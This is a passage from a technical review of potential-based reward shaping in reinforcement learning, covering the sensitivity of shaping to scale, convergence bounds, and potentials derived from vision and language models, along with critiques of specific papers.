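The first term is the same for every action in s₀, so it adds noise without favouring any of them. The others depend on where the action leads. Suppose that one action leads to states whose potential is too high by 10, another leads to states with no error, and γ is 0.99. The false advantage of the first action is:

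| λ | Error in the next state only | Error in every later state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 8.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

A common setting such as λ = 0.95 removes nearly all the influence of a single overrated state, but it gives little protection against a whole region whose potential is too high. In that case, the agent depends on the critic to learn the error and subtract it.

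Even at λ = 1, the potential's scale can slow learning through the first term. If the errors vary by hundreds between states and the real advantages are around 1, the agent needs many more samples to tell good actions from bad. If the program also rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard size, it shrinks the real differences along with the noise.

Schulman and colleagues varied λ with a learned critic and no separate potential. On cart-pole, with 21 random seeds, policies improved fastest for λ between 0.92 and 0.98. A simulated two-legged walker did best with λ between 0.96 and 0.99. Relying on the critic after a single step caused too much bias and poor results. The identity suggests that a wrong potential would also be most harmful at low λ, though Schulman and colleagues did not test this directly.

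*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) reports a related finding by Westenbroek and colleagues. Shaping with an accurate value function let an agent learn with a discount factor of zero, which means it considered only the next reward. When the function was too inaccurate, they had to raise the discount factor, which makes an agent look further ahead and rely less on the shaping function.

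### Scaling the hints for a running robot

Jeon and colleagues also ran one of the few direct comparisons of how sensitive potential-based and ordinary shaping are to scale. They trained a simulated humanoid robot to run, using PPO with γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95. The basic reward encouraged matching a commanded speed and turning rate and penalised wasteful movements. Three further terms favoured an upright body, a certain height and a symmetrical leg posture. One version gave the robot these terms as a reward on every step, and another used them as potentials.

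With tuned weights and ten runs per version, shaping hardly affected learning speed. The potential-based agents learned slightly faster than the others and reached slightly higher returns. Their runs also differed less, with a variance of 0.95, compared with 1.91 for ordinary shaping and 2.03 for the basic reward.

The researchers then multiplied the weight of each term by factors from 0.1 to 10. Potential-based agents performed about the same across this range. When the terms were large ordinary rewards, the robot pursued them at the expense of running. The reward for staying upright was especially harmful because a running body naturally leans and sways.

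The sizes of the rewards help explain this. At ten times its tuned weight, the ordinary term for staying upright can add 50 to the reward on every step, five times the maximum reward for matching its speed. The potential-based term, with a scaled weight of 10, rewards only changes in posture, so a robot that stands still gains nothing from it.

That is exactly true because Jeon and colleagues left γ out of the shaping reward. They had found that discounting the potentials made learning unstable, which agrees with Grześ and Kudenko's earlier analysis. Leaving out γ gives up formal policy invariance, but at these settings it adds a bonus of at most 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 per step, 500 times smaller than the ordinary term.

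The sweep suggests that sensible hints do little harm when they are ten times too strong. It did not test misleading hints, or anything near the factor of 10,000 at which Grześ's agent failed in a maze with dead ends. Jeon and colleagues also point out that the control rate affects the scale of the shaping reward. The robot chose an action 100 times a second, and a potential changes less over a shorter step. If a designer doubles the control rate without changing the other rewards given per step, the shaping reward for the same movement becomes about half as large relative to those rewards.

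### When the agent's own estimate is the potential

Adamczyk and colleagues use η max Q(s, a) as the potential, so the designer does not have to invent one. The potential's errors then come from the agent's own estimates, and a large η could feed them back into learning.

The paper proves convergence by asking when an update must bring two different sets of Q-values closer together. Each full update multiplies the largest difference between them by at most

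|η| + γ|1 + η|

This is below 1 if η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). At γ = 0.99, the value used for the Atari games, the upper limit is about 0.005. The smallest non-zero η tried on those games, 0.5, was about 100 times that limit, and the best, near 2, was about 400 times that limit.

Part of the explanation is that the proof assumes full updates. In a two-state loop where one state's estimates are too high by some amount and the other's are too low by the same amount, each sweep with learning rate α multiplies the error by

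1 − α(1 + η)(1 + γ)

The error decays to zero if α(1 + η)(1 + γ) is below 2. For α = 1 this gives the limit in the proof, but for α = 0.1 it allows any η up to about 9. This calculation is for tabular learning and doesn't give a limit for an Atari network, but it shows how learning can converge with small updates under a potential that would prevent convergence with full updates.

Some of the benefit may also come from a higher effective learning rate. Adamczyk and colleagues prove that, for a simple method that learns state values, shaping with η is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η and dividing the rewards by the same number. For Q-values, shaping also adds a term that, when η is positive, pushes the values of different actions in the same state further apart, which makes up for the smaller rewards. The shaped and unshaped Atari agents had the same nominal learning rate,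 so an unshaped agent with a higher rate might have performed closer to the shaped one.

In runs of ten million steps, the method raised the median score across 40 games from 45% to 60% of the human level. With the best non-zero η for each game, scores improved by more than 10% in 21 games and fell in six. These counts overstate the method's benefit because the researchers chose the best of six settings for each game from only five runs per setting. Negative values of η, which the proof permits, did worse than η = 10, so the proven range poorly predicted which scales would slow the network's learning.

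The potential could come from either of two networks, because DQN keeps a second, slower-changing copy of its network to make the learning targets more stable. The method gave a clear benefit only when the potential came from the current network, although the copy seemed the safer choice.

### Potentials from vision and language models

Recent work uses a pretrained model to choose the potential, which makes errors in the potential's content likely. Müller and Kudenko (2026) built potentials for robot tasks from a vision-language model's comparisons of images and measured both the errors and their effect.

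They took 100 images from each of seven tasks and asked the models which image in each pair was closer to the goal, showing every pair in both orders. Accuracy ranged from 48% to 75%, compared with 49.5% for always picking the first image. On the four robot-arm tasks, the model preferred whichever image came second at least 80% of the time. Shaped agents still learned slightly faster than unshaped ones on the two tasks where accuracy was no better than chance.

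In a more controlled test on one of those tasks, opening a door, the researchers replaced the model with a program that knew the right answer and reversed it with a chosen probability. They trained 20 agents at each level of accuracy. When fewer than half the answers were correct, agents tended to do worse early in training than agents trained without shaping. Later, agents at every level of accuracy outperformed the unshaped agents, even when the answers used for the potential were always wrong. The paper suggests that even false guidance may have made exploration more efficient.

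The small scale of the potential probably contributed to this result. The researchers kept the potential below 0.9, while the task gives a reward of 1 for every step that the door stays open. If γ is 0.99, the value of an open door can be close to 100, so even a completely false potential shifts the values by less than 1% of that. The cap cannot explain how the agents first opened the door, because there was no task reward before then to outweigh the false hints. The researchers varied the accuracy of the answers but not the size of the potential, so their results don't show how a larger false potential would have behaved.

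The potential also changed during training because the researchers kept collecting answers and retraining the network that computes it. They recalculated the shaping rewards for stored experiences after these changes. Bahrpeyma questions whether the guarantee for changing potentials covers this. If a program updates only Φ(s′) in a stored step, the shaping rewards no longer cancel. Updating both Φ(s) and Φ(s′) makes them cancel, but each revision gives the agent's network a new function to fit, so the agent may have to correct errors in its estimates more than once, as with Devlin and Kudenko's random potentials.

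Language models can also score progress from a written description of the state. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) proposes using such a score as the potential and says that a bad one "can slow learning arbitrarily". The researchers did not measure this. In their pilot, they trained agents to find a key and open a door, but they turned shaping off because scoring every step on their hardware would have taken weeks.

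In that pilot, agents that received a language model's plan succeeded in 9.3% of episodes, compared with 28.1% for ordinary PPO. We can't conclude anything about the potential from this gap, because there were three runs of each kind, the uncertainty ranges overlapped, and training lasted 30,000 steps on a task that usually needs about 500,000. The agents with plans also remained stuck on their first subgoal because the program that checked for completed subgoals did not recognise the model's wording.

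Hounwanou and colleagues found that the best policy in a three-state task stayed the same under four potentials with values up to 20 times the reward. But the shaped return they give for a constant potential of 1 shows that they gave the terminal state a nonzero potential. If that state had a potential of −2 and the others 0, moving back and forth between the first two states would be worth more (−0.47) than going straight to the end (−0.72).

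Their shaping formula has a further gap when the plan moves from one subgoal to the next. The potential depends on both the state and the current subgoal g, but the formula uses the old subgoal in both terms:

F = γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g)

If the next step uses a new subgoal g′, it subtracts Φ(s′, g′), which does not cancel the γΦ(s′, g) the agent just received. Suppose Φ is 1 for the subgoal just completed and 0 for the next one. The agent then keeps a bonus of γ for each subgoal it completes, so adding needless subgoals to a plan increases the total bonus. Replacing γΦ(s′, g) with γΦ(s′, g′) would restore the cancellation.
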